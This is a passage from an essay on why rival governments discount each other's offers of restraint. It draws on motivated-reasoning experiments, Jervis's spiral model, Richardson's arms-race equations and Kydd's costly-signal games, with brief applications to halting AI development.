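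Cohen looked for this in American attitudes to welfare in *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the last of his four studies, 49 liberal students read about a programme that guaranteed training and work to poor people. Half of them also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. The students then wrote letters about the programme, believing that an institute would use them to inform public policy. Among those without the party information, 76 per cent wrote in favour, while 71 per cent of those with it wrote against. Coders who did not know which version each student had read then sorted the students' written thoughts. The article was consistent with either assumption, but students who believed their party opposed the programme more often assumed that it provided only menial work, while the others more often assumed that it paid good wages.

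Some parts of the programme were unambiguous, such as a tax incentive for employers and a rule that welfare recipients had to take part. The party information didn't change students' opinions of most of these features, but students who thought their party opposed the programme wrote more about the compulsory rule, which both groups disliked. So a hostile signal can change what readers notice as well as how they interpret vague words.

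The slant in students' thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect on their attitudes. This is a statistical estimate, since Cohen did not assign people particular thoughts, and students may have formed an opinion first and then produced thoughts to match. The study also changed the positions of the students' own party and its opponents together. Maoz and colleagues studied rereading between actual adversaries, but neither experiment isolates it completely. A researcher could do so by writing a vague and a precise version of one plan and changing the author of each. Cohen tried something similar by making the supporting arguments vague in one version and specific in another. Students rated the specific arguments as equally strong whether or not they had read that Democrats opposed the programme, but the party information lowered their support for it as much as it did when the arguments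 were vague.

Participants in all four studies were also unaware that their party's position had influenced them. They denied it, though they expected the position to influence other people, especially their political opponents. So when an official sincerely reports having judged a rival's call on its merits, that is little evidence that they did.

### What changes once an offer is on the table

A proposal can also lose value when no enemy is involved, as it did in the divestment dispute. One explanation is that people want what they cannot have, a response psychologists call reactance. The divestment experiment is better suited to detecting reactance than a survey about Gorbachev, but it did not rule out the possibility that students were drawing inferences from the university's choice. An institution choosing between two concessions will tend to grant the one that gives up less, so students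 could reasonably conclude that the plan they were getting was the smaller concession. If the university had chosen between the plans by lottery, its choice would have carried no information about them, and any remaining preference for the other plan would have come from wanting what was withheld.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose two countries each agree to scrap 100 missiles, and each minds losing one of its own as much as it welcomes the other side losing two. Both will see the even trade as a bad one. This helps to explain why rivals fail to agree, but it cannot by itself explain a source gap, because every reader in such an experiment judges the same trade and only the proposer's name differs. To isolate loss aversion, a researcher would keep the proposer fixed and describe one outcome in two ways, as giving something up and as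 going without something one never had. Calls for a halt can differ in the same way. Switching off a system that banks already use is a loss, while postponing the next one is a forgone gain, and the recipient may resist the first much harder.

An offer can also raise the recipient's aspirations. When management grants a week's holiday without a fight, the union may conclude that it could have had two, and the week then looks poor by comparison even though it is worth as much as before. This reaction is partly reasonable, because the offer is evidence of how far the proposer is willing to go, and a recipient that can wait may do better by asking for more. Most experiments ask only whether people like the plan, so they cannot distinguish a changed view of what is available from a changed view of what the offer is worth. The Stanford test that took ratings before and after a real announcement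 could have picked up rising aspirations but could not isolate them. Researchers could isolate them by asking people, before and after an announcement, how much good the plan would do and what is the least they would accept. If only the second answer changed, aspirations would be the cause.

The remaining cause is hostile scrutiny by hard-liners. A plan that nobody has offered attracts few critics. Once an adversary proposes it, people who oppose any deal search it for faults and publicise them, so everyone else hears more objections. Surveys in which each person reads a page alone cannot detect this effect. It may have affected the before-and-after test at Stanford, but that test cannot separate it from other causes.

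The nearest controlled evidence comes from the second of two experiments in Little and Nunnari (2025), *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They randomly assigned people to argue for or against real American ballot measures. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the measure than people assigned to argue against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Both groups read the same information, so having a case to make while reading must have changed what people took from it. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to this than ordinary voters. A hard-liner who decides to oppose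 a rival's call for restraint before reading it is in much the same position as the people who learned their side beforehand, although the experiment involved no foreign adversary and participants did not choose their side.

### Why a source gap alone cannot separate bias from inference

In Cohen's first study, students' support for a welfare plan depended heavily on which party backed it, though this alone does little to show that they were unreasonable. Cohen gave 79 liberal and conservative students a report on one of two plans and varied which party supported the plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years. The harsh one paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of eighteen months. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed a plan and 3.15 when Republicans did, while conservatives averaged 5.49 with Republican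 backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Whether the plan was generous or harsh made no detectable difference to either group's support, though in a later study without party labels, liberals clearly preferred the generous plan.

This may reflect judgement as well as loyalty. A student who trusts her party's experts, and who knows that 95 per cent of its representatives support a plan, has a reason to think that the plan does something useful that the newspaper report left out. Cohen's data contain a sign of such reasoning that he had not predicted. Students rated a plan higher when it went against the presumed leanings of its backers. With Republican support, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic support, the harsh plan did better, at 4.59 against 3.88, although that difference was only marginally significant. A Republican who backs generous welfare presumably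 has some reason beyond habit, and readers may have given the plan credit for it. Cohen lists this kind of trust as one possible explanation. Students may also have preferred moderates or read surprising messages more closely, and the study was not able to distinguish between these explanations.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made the general objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. An experimenter who changes the name on a proposal intends to change only whether the reader wants to believe in it, but the name also changes other things that affect the reader's conclusions, such as how reliable the author seems. With random assignment, the experimenter can still conclude that the name caused the difference in ratings, but not which of these changes was responsible.

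Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, went further, with a mathematical result. A person's belief after a message can be written as a sum, on the scale of log-odds:

belief after = belief before + weight of the evidence + pull of the motive

An observer who sees only how a belief changed cannot tell how much of the change came from the last term. Little shows that, in a natural model of this kind, every person with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", somebody with no motive and different starting beliefs who would reach the same conclusion after any message. An observer therefore cannot tell which of two groups is biased by comparing how they react to the same information.

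In the earlier example, the recipient of a rival's call for a halt lowered its estimate that the alarm was real from 20 to 10 per cent. This was a misreading only if, as the example assumed, a truly alarmed government was three times as likely to send the message as one without cause for alarm. If the recipient instead believed that a government without cause was 2.25 times as likely to send it, as a trick, the odds that the alarm was real would fall from 1:4 to 1:9, a probability of 10 per cent. Outsiders who saw only the drop could not tell whether it came from hatred or from a different estimate of how often the rival bluffs.

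If the discount is reasonable, the author's name should matter less as readers learn more about the plan. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while prompting people to think harder did not. That fits the idea that people use the name in place of missing facts, but it does not prove it. Facts might also distract readers from their dislikes, and in the Israeli experiments the adversary's name still mattered when readers had a detailed plan in front of them. The two large experiments also cast doubt on Cohen's stronger claim that party position almost entirely overrides content. His first study supporting that claim had about nine students in each of eight groups.

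### Designs that would separate them

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a valid test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that earlier studies have not done this cleanly. Another approach is to design the test so that a reasonable person would learn nothing from the message. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, did this with about 1,000 Americans. He asked them factual questions with numerical answers, such as crime rates, and had each person give a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then received a message saying that the true answer was above, or below, their figure. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants had to judge which had sent it.

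Participants had just said that "above" and "below" were equally likely, so neither message gave any clue to its source. Someone reasoning correctly would have rated both equally likely to be true. Instead, people rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). Thaler repeated the finding a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan. Differences in prior belief cannot explain the gap, because each message was built around the reader's own estimate. So people do distort evidence towards what they would like to believe, at least when they have nothing else to guide them.

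Little and Nunnari's other experiment used more natural material and found no such distortion. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot measures, each with supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present a measure as backed by either one. Participants saw the endorsements either before or after a short argument about the measure. The order should not matter to someone who reasons correctly, but someone protecting a party loyalty should dismiss awkward arguments more readily after learning the party's position. Endorsements influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, but the order made no difference. Despite the large effect of endorsements, this test showed no sign of bias in how people handled the arguments.

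As Little and Nunnari acknowledge, the order test cannot detect a motive that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began. This limit matters for old rivalries, because officials who have distrusted a rival for thirty years may process a new message correctly but start from beliefs that wishful or fearful thinking produced long ago.

Neither experiment involved offers, but the selection formula provides a benchmark for one that does. A researcher could generate several hundred imaginary deals, drawing the two players' payoffs at a known correlation, and tell every recipient the correlation. A computer would pass on each deal that benefited the proposer and discard the rest. Half the recipients would have a proposer from a rival country, and half a proposer from a neutral one. Recipients would see only that a deal had arrived, and would earn money for accurately estimating its worth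 to them. The correct estimates are −0.80, 0 and +0.40 for correlations of −1, 0 and 0.5, whoever the proposer is, so any difference between the two groups would be bias. A correlation of 0.5 would be the most informative, because sound inference would raise the estimate while hostility would lower it.

Researchers could use the lottery again for real proposals, where nobody knows the correlation. They would tell readers that negotiators from the adversary, or from a neutral country, had drawn their plan by lot from a list written by a third party. Readers could then infer nothing about the plan from the negotiators' interests, so inferences about why the negotiators had picked it could not explain any remaining source gap.

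No one appears to have published either experiment with offers between adversaries. The closest measurement of the bias alone is Thaler's 9 points, which comes from supporters of two American parties judging whether news was true. The source gap against a neutral author typically seems to be 10 to 25 points, but it includes both the bias and the reasonable discount, and nobody has measured how much of the gap each accounts for.

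## How defensive moves come to be read as offensive: the spiral model

A biased judgement of one offer may prevent a deal between two governments. When they watch each other's armed forces for years, each judgement also shapes the next move, and a small misreading can grow into a large one. Herz and Butterfield described this process, and Jervis added the conditions that speed it up or stop it.

### One turn of the cycle

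Take two states, A and B, that both want only to be safe.

1. A fears an attack and strengthens its forces or its alliances.
2. B sees the new forces but not the fear behind them. The other side "cannot see the inside of your mind", as Butterfield put it in a passage that the website E-International Relations quotes, so B can never be as sure of A's intentions as A is. Being unsure, B prepares for the worst.
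3. B builds up its own forces.
4. A, assuming that its peaceful aims are obvious, concludes that only a hostile state would have responded in this way, and builds further.

Jervis found an example of the fourth step in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof of guilt, even if the Soviet government objected out of fear.

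A state can likewise fail to see how its own weapons threaten others. Before 1914 the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy threatened Germany's colonies and trade. A government that misses this will think that new weapons cost only money, and that building more is the safe choice when in doubt.

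A could try to explain itself, but B has little reason to believe the explanation. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, recalls that the German emperor told a British newspaper his navy was meant for use against the Japanese. The claim only made relations with Britain worse.

Governments sometimes notice the fourth step and stop taking it. By the 1970s, Jervis reports, most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36 per cent of military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Jervis thinks this change helps explain why tension between the two countries eased in that decade.

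### Two variables and four situations

Defensive moves only sometimes set off this cycle. Jervis argued that its strength depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The second is whether weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours.

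The first variable has two parts. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If it is less than a dollar, each response can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the arms race dies down. The other is whether a state does better to attack first with the forces it has or to wait to be attacked, which matters most in a crisis.

Diplomats between the world wars argued at length over whether offensive weapons could be told apart from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that practical people could still recognise the clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them. Fixed guns and fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, whereas heavy mobile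 artillery is especially useful for breaking through a neighbour's defences. Few weapons are as easy to classify as these, and fortifications can also shelter an army that is preparing to attack elsewhere.

Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma operates, but peaceful states can often all be safe enough. Most of history. |
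| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can ignore each other's defences, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had convinced Europe's leaders that attack had the advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defence so heavily that, in Jervis's view, the decade before the war would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood their own weapons. They thought that whoever moved first would win, and in the summer of 1914 each side hurried to mobilise before the other.

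A restraint proposal can be designed to make it harder for either side to attack. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without strong bases on the other side. Both countries became safer from each other because both had given up some ability to attack.

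AI systems look unfavourable on the second variable, whether defensive capabilities can be told apart from offensive ones. A system that finds weaknesses in computer networks can be used to repair the owner's networks or to break into someone else's, and a rival cannot tell from outside which use the owner intends.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had described the same process in equations before the Second World War. Let x be A's level of arms and y be B's. Then the rate at which each side's arms change is

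dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = m·x − b·y + h

The first term is the reaction to the other side. A adds k units a year for every unit that B has, and B adds m for every unit that A has. The second term is fatigue, the expense and weariness that grow with a state's own arms and slow further building, at rate a for A and b for B. The last term is grievance, written g for A and h for B. It covers every motive for arming that does not depend on how many weapons the other side has, including old quarrels and ambition. A negative grievance represents goodwill.

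If two states start with no arms, have fatigue and grievance both set at 1, and share the same reaction coefficient k, their arms stay equal. Each side's level x then follows dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 1. When k is below 1, arms level off at x = 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9. For k = 1.1 the formula gives −10, but arms can't be negative, and they grow without limit.

| Reaction coefficient | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Final level |
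|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 17.2 | 1,474 | none |

After a year, the race that will level off and the one that will escalate without limit differ by about a tenth of a unit, too little for any intelligence service to measure with confidence. Governments may therefore take years to learn which kind of race they are in.

When the two sides react differently, the race settles if k × m is less than a × b. If fatigue is 1 for both sides, and a nervous state has a reaction coefficient of 1.5 while its rival's is 0.5, then k × m is 0.75 and the race settles with the nervous state at 10 units and the calm one at 6. One government can therefore keep a race within bounds by reacting less, even if it cannot change how its rival behaves.

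Misperception raises the reaction coefficient. If both states overestimate the threat from each of the other's weapons by a fifth, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and the final level rises from 2 to 2.5. A coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.96, and the final level rises from 5 to 25. A coefficient of 0.9 becomes 1.08, and the arms race never levels off. If only B makes the error at 0.9, A ends with about 68 units and B with about 74, instead of the 10 each they would have with accurate perceptions. A modest bias therefore does much more harm when the rivals already react strongly to each other.

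Dislike that stays the same whatever the other side does belongs in the grievance term instead, and it does less damage than alarm that grows with each new weapon. Raising grievance by a fifth raises the final level by a fifth, from 2 to 2.4 or from 10 to 12, but it cannot turn a stable race into a runaway one.

Strong reactions can also drive arms levels down. If both sides have goodwill of 1 (a grievance of −1) and a reaction coefficient of 1.1, arms rise without limit when both start above 10 but fall to zero when both start below it. A joint cut from 12 to 8 would therefore make arms fall instead of rise, without any change in either side's goodwill or reaction coefficient.

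Jervis's first variable helps to explain where the coefficient comes from. Where defence is easier than attack, a state can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it, so its reaction tends to be weak. Where attack is easier, the state has to respond quickly and heavily, and Jervis observes that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations include no judgement about whether the rival is frightened or greedy, which the recipient of a restraint proposal most needs to know.

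### When restraint calms a rival and when it emboldens one

In Richardson's terms, a security seeker has a positive reaction coefficient, so it arms less when its rival does. An expansionist state's coefficient may be zero or negative, because a weaker rival makes aggression look more profitable. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, draws the usual policy conclusion that a greedy state should be deterred but an insecure one needs a different approach, because the measures that deter the first will frighten the second.

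How sure does a state need to be that its rival is a security seeker before it holds back? Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, answer this with a simple game. Each side either holds back or arms. Count mutual restraint as 1 and mutual arming as 0. A state that holds back while the other arms gets −L, and a state that arms while the other holds back gets W, which is less than 1. An expansionist always arms. If p is the chance that the rival is an expansionist, and a rival that is not one will hold back, then

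value of holding back = (1 − p) × 1 − p × L

value of arming = (1 − p) × W

Holding back is the better choice as long as p, the chance that the rival is an expansionist, is no greater than (1 − W)/(1 − W + L). With W = 0.5 and L = 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. If the loss from being cheated is four times as large (L = 2), the limit falls to 20 per cent, and at L = 8 it is about 6 per cent.

How much a government would lose by being cheated may explain why two governments with the same information respond differently. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the continent because it was an island and could stop an aggressor late. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides, and by the time an aggressor was evident, Austria would already be in grave danger. So Austria claimed a right to interfere in other states to prevent revolutions,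 and Britain rejected the claim.

The limit applies to both sides. Suppose everybody knows that A is harmless, but A thinks B is probably an expansionist. A will arm, and B will foresee this and arm too. Being trusted therefore doesn't prevent mutual arming if one's own mistrust is plain to see. Even when both sides are under the limit, both may still arm, as in the Stag Hunt.

A government that tries not to mistake a defensive state for an aggressor can end up mistaking an aggressor for a defensive state, and the reverse can also happen. The British were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Their policy was well suited to a Germany that accepted the existing order, but Jervis concludes that it "helped destroy Europe". The French had taken the opposite risk in the 1920s,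 when they kept a larger army and responded quickly to German assertiveness, which may have caused needless hostility.

Glaser, in the notes to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats greed and the desire for security as separate motives, so a state can have both. Restraint may calm such a state's fear while feeding its ambition. Randall Schweller objects that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor to resist. That would be right if everyone could identify the aggressor. When they cannot, its peaceful neighbours still have to decide how to treat each other, and each may suspect the wrong state.

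### Whether a spiral needs a mistake

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three causes. The first is tragedy, which involves no error. A state knows that its measures will threaten and provoke others, but sees no other way to be safe. The other two causes are blunders. In one, a state punishes others in the mistaken belief that threats will make them comply, an error Van Evera attributes to Kaiser Wilhelm II. In the other, a state misjudges what its rival cares about, as when American leaders in 1950 failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping US troops away from the Yalu River, on its border with Korea.

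The three need different remedies. Better history teaching or more empathy might prevent the blunders, but neither would help in a tragedy, where each side already understands the other's position and has good reason to be afraid.

Jervis did not fully explain how states that make no errors could come to think worse of each other. Glaser points out that if B matches A's build-up, A loses the safety it had just gained, but A ends up worse off than before the build-up only if something else also changes, such as B's opinion of A.

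Kydd's model explains how a defensive buildup can raise suspicion. Each state is unsure what the other wants and whether the other is afraid of it. The second doubt matters because a security seeker that feels safe has no need to build arms. Suppose that B sees a 20 per cent chance that A is an expansionist, and that every expansionist would build. If B thinks half of all security seekers would also be frightened enough to build, then seeing A build should raise its estimate to 33 per cent. If B thinks every security seeker would build, its estimate should stay at 20 per cent. As Glaser notes, B will become more suspicious as long as it sees some chance that A already felt safe.

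Error can make this much worse. Suppose half of security seekers would in fact be frightened of B, but B thinks its peacefulness is so obvious that only a tenth would be. B's estimate that A is an expansionist then jumps from 20 to 71 per cent. Uncertainty justifies 13 points of the rise, and the other 38 come from B's assumption that its good intentions are visible, which Acheson also assumed about the North Atlantic treaty.

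Kydd thus showed that a spiral can start without bias. His model cannot show that historical spirals started that way, and the Senate hearing suggests that bias was present in at least one. He also found that security seekers risk war with each other only if striking first brings an advantage. Without that advantage, the spiral would produce suspicion and expensive armies, but neither side would gain by attacking out of fear.

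In later work, Kydd argued that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a fifth of rivals are expansionists that always arm, the rest hold back, and an observer mistakes restraint for arming one time in ten. Then 29 per cent of the rivals it believes are arming are actually holding back. If it makes the mistake one time in fifty, the figure falls to 7 per cent.

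Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the same two states meet repeatedly. They call a wrong reading of an action a misperception, and not knowing how the other side read one's own action a misunderstanding. If both sides can see each misreading, a peaceful state knows when to try again, and two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other. If misreadings are private, a state that held back and then meets hostility cannot tell whether the other side is hostile or is responding to a hostile act it thought it saw. One misreading can then trap both in conflict, and serious conflict can remain likely even when misreadings become very rare. They assume, however, that each player cares only about the present round. A government that valued the future would have more reason to risk a peaceful move to win trust.

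In the same chapter's model, when misreadings are unlikely, peace is easier to sustain if one government halts first than if both sides choose at once, because the first mover can expect restraint in return. Suppose W = 0.5, L = 1, and the second side responds to the move it believes it saw. With no misreading, the first mover can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that the other is an expansionist, compared with 33 per cent if they choose together. The advantage shrinks as misreading becomes more common and disappears when one peaceful move in four looks hostile. If half of them do, halting first is not worthwhile even against a rival that is certainly peaceful. A recipient that suspects a trick would do better to say so than to stay silent, because the proposer would then know that its message had been misread.

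### Whether great powers can do anything but compete

In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) denies that states can be in the safer situations Jervis describes. He argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma, that it almost always makes them compete, and that this account fits the record from 1871 to 1990 better than theories about attack and defence do. His argument builds on an earlier article, *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), where he held that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) likewise describes competition as endemic among industrialised great powers.

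Glaser, writing in the same tradition, reaches a different conclusion. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay he recalls arguing in 1995 that cooperation, and even unilateral restraint, could be a state's best option in an insecure world. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate. Neither had to trust the other's intentions in general, because both were safer if neither could expect to escape retaliation. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he makes the related point that a build-up should be judged by whether it is the state's best way to be secure, which is true of some build-ups but not others.

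Rosato could answer that such treaties are rare and do not last, and Jervis himself listed only a few. Both superpowers went on adding warheads to their missiles after 1972, and the United States left the treaty thirty years later. The historical dispute also depends on what counts as competition. Rosato allows that great powers may compete more or less intensely. Two states that settle at 2 units of arms and two that build up to 1,474 are both competing, but only the second pair is in much danger. Constant uncertainty need not rule out restraint, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game restraint requires only that mistrust stay below a limit.

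Rosato's case is more persuasive for long agreements than for short ones. Intentions are hard to know partly because governments change and cannot bind their successors. That matters a great deal for a thirty-year treaty but much less for a halt of a few days, when the same leaders will be in office at the end. If the danger is real, stopping may also be safer for each state individually, whatever it thinks of its rival.

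### The Cold War objection

The sharpest historical objection comes from Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, written against critics of American nuclear modernisation. They reviewed major changes in American nuclear policy from the late 1960s onwards, interviewed people who had taken part, and found virtually no evidence that other countries matched American restraint. Several interviewees cited Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Franklin Miller, a former defence official, pointed out that the Soviet Union did not follow when the United States moved to a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles.

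If this is right, the deterrence model fits the Soviet Union better than the spiral model does, and a government that shows restraint should expect little in return. But the paper rejects only the narrower claim that the United States led an action-reaction race, and accepts that the two sides' programmes interacted. It also says that Soviet developments often led Washington to rethink its forces, which is one half of a spiral. The remaining question is whether the Soviet reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations was close to zero. If it was, the product of the two coefficients was also close to zero, and no runaway was possible even if Washington reacted strongly.

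Brown's remark cannot settle this, because a state that is behind can keep building after its rival makes a cut. Suppose the Soviet reaction coefficient is 0.5, with fatigue and grievance at 1, and that the United States has 10 units of arms and the Soviet Union has 2. Soviet arms grow by 4 units a year (0.5 × 10 − 2 + 1). If the United States cuts to 8, they still grow by 3 a year. An American official would see the Soviet Union building whether or not America cuts, even though the cut has slowed the build-up by a quarter. A fair test would compare the Soviet build-up after a cut with what it would have been without one, and allow for the years between a decision to build a missile and the spending on it.

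Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, whom the paper quotes, found only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in the two countries' defence spending. Long delays in responding could explain the weak correlation, but so could a Soviet programme that followed its own plans, and spending totals alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The totals also do not record the offers of restraint that Soviet leaders made between 1955 and 1988, or whether Washington believed them.

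## When a rival believes an offer of restraint: costly signals and the Soviet offers of 1955 to 1988

Soviet leaders made those offers in public, but words alone could not show Washington whether the leaders were sincere. Kydd had earlier shown that two security seekers can come to fear each other without making any mistake. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that they can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating.

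### What a first cut can prove

In Kydd's model, two states play a game twice, with different stakes each time. Each knows its own aims but has to guess the other's from what the other does in the first round.

Take some invented values for the second round. A security seeker gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from arming while the other side holds back, 2 from mutual arming, and 0 from holding back while the other side arms. An expansionist has the same values except that it gets 5 from exploiting the other's restraint, so it arms whatever it expects the other to do. A security seeker would rather match the other side. Its choice depends on p, the probability that the other side is a security seeker that will hold back:

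value of restraint = 4p

value of arming = 3p + 2(1 − p)

Restraint is the better choice if p is at least two-thirds. Two security seekers that each put p at one half will both arm, and each will get 2 when it could have had 4.

One of the two states could try to escape mutual arming by making a unilateral cut before the main decision. Suppose the recipient is a security seeker that will hold back if the cut convinces it and will arm otherwise. A security-seeking proposer gains 2 by convincing it (a payoff of 4 instead of 2), and an expansionist gains 3 (5 instead of 2). A security seeker will make the cut only if it costs less than 2, and an expansionist will be deterred from making it only if it costs more than 3. A cut that costs both types the same can't meet both conditions. At a cost of 1 both would make it, and at 4 neither would. At 2.5 only the expansionist would, so the less trustworthy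 state would be the one willing to make the larger sacrifice.

The size of a cut alone therefore proves little. A persuasive cut hurts an expansionist much more than a security seeker. Scrapping the bridging equipment that an invading army needs to cross rivers might do this, since an expansionist can lose its conquest while a security seeker loses little beyond the equipment. Switching off AI systems is less suitable, because a government that really stops loses much the same revenue and research time whether the danger is real or invented, and one that secretly keeps a copy running loses less than one that stops.

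The proposer is also unsure whether the recipient is a security seeker. If it puts the chance at 80 per cent, winning the recipient's trust is worth 1.2 on average to a security-seeking proposer and 2.4 to an expansionist one. The cut then has to hurt an expansionist at least twice as much as it hurts a security seeker, where one and a half times was enough without this doubt. If the proposer puts the chance at only two-thirds, the cut has to hurt an expansionist at least three times as much.

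In Kydd's model, both sides choose at once in each of two rounds. Holding back exposes a state to the same risk whatever its aims, but an expansionist also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. If the first-round payoffs are s times those of the second, holding back in the first round rather than arming lowers a security seeker's average payoff in that round by s(2 − 3p) and an expansionist's by s(2 − p). The trust it earns raises their second-round payoffs by 2p and 3p respectively. Security seekers hold back in the first round and expansionists arm if the gain from trust exceeds the first-round loss for a security seeker but not for an expansionist.

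| Chance that the other side is a security seeker | Smallest s that an expansionist would not fake | Largest s that a security seeker would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At 40 per cent, a first round works if its stakes are between 0.75 and 1 times those of the second round. At 33 per cent, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.67. At 25 per cent no first round works, because any round small enough for a frightened security seeker to risk is also small enough for an expansionist to fake. Rosato and other critics of reassurance call this the Goldilocks problem and say that the right conditions rarely or never occur in practice.

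Kydd was more hopeful in a 2005 book, arguing that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". In the game above, that is false once trust falls below two in seven. An expansionist in that game gains more from deceiving its rival (3) than a security seeker gains from winning its rival's trust (2), so when trust is very low the expansionist is more willing to take the first risk. Kydd's 2000 article had made reassurance depend on the opposite condition, that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Whether two particular rivals meet that condition depends on their aims, which the signal is supposed to reveal.

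### The same game in a laboratory

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. In each game a computer paired two players at random and privately assigned each to be a security seeker or an expansionist. A security seeker earned $1 from mutual restraint, 67 cents from exploiting the other player, 33 cents from mutual arming and nothing from showing restraint alone. An expansionist earned 67 cents from mutual restraint and $1 from exploiting the other player, and the other payments were the same. With these payments, the other player's trust is worth the same to both types, so in theory, at any level of trust, there is some first round in which the two types would act differently.

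Players knew that their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being a security seeker. They chose whether to hold back in the first round, saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and stated how sure they were. Then they chose again. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second round.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the choices to hold back, so a partner could learn little from that choice. When the first round was worth twice as much, security seekers made nearly 85 per cent of the choices to hold back. Players' trust also rose more when a partner held back at high stakes than at low stakes. However, fewer security seekers were willing to hold back at high stakes, so pairs of them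 reached mutual restraint in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

Pairs of security seekers did not reach mutual restraint very often. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes the model predicted that every such pair would end in mutual restraint. The best rate at any stakes was just over 40 per cent. Even among pairs told that the chance was two-thirds, it peaked at 54 per cent. Mutual restraint needs two people to hold back, so a rate of 54 per cent would mean that about 73 per cent of individuals did so, if partners chose independently. Nearly half the pairs still ended up in a needless conflict.

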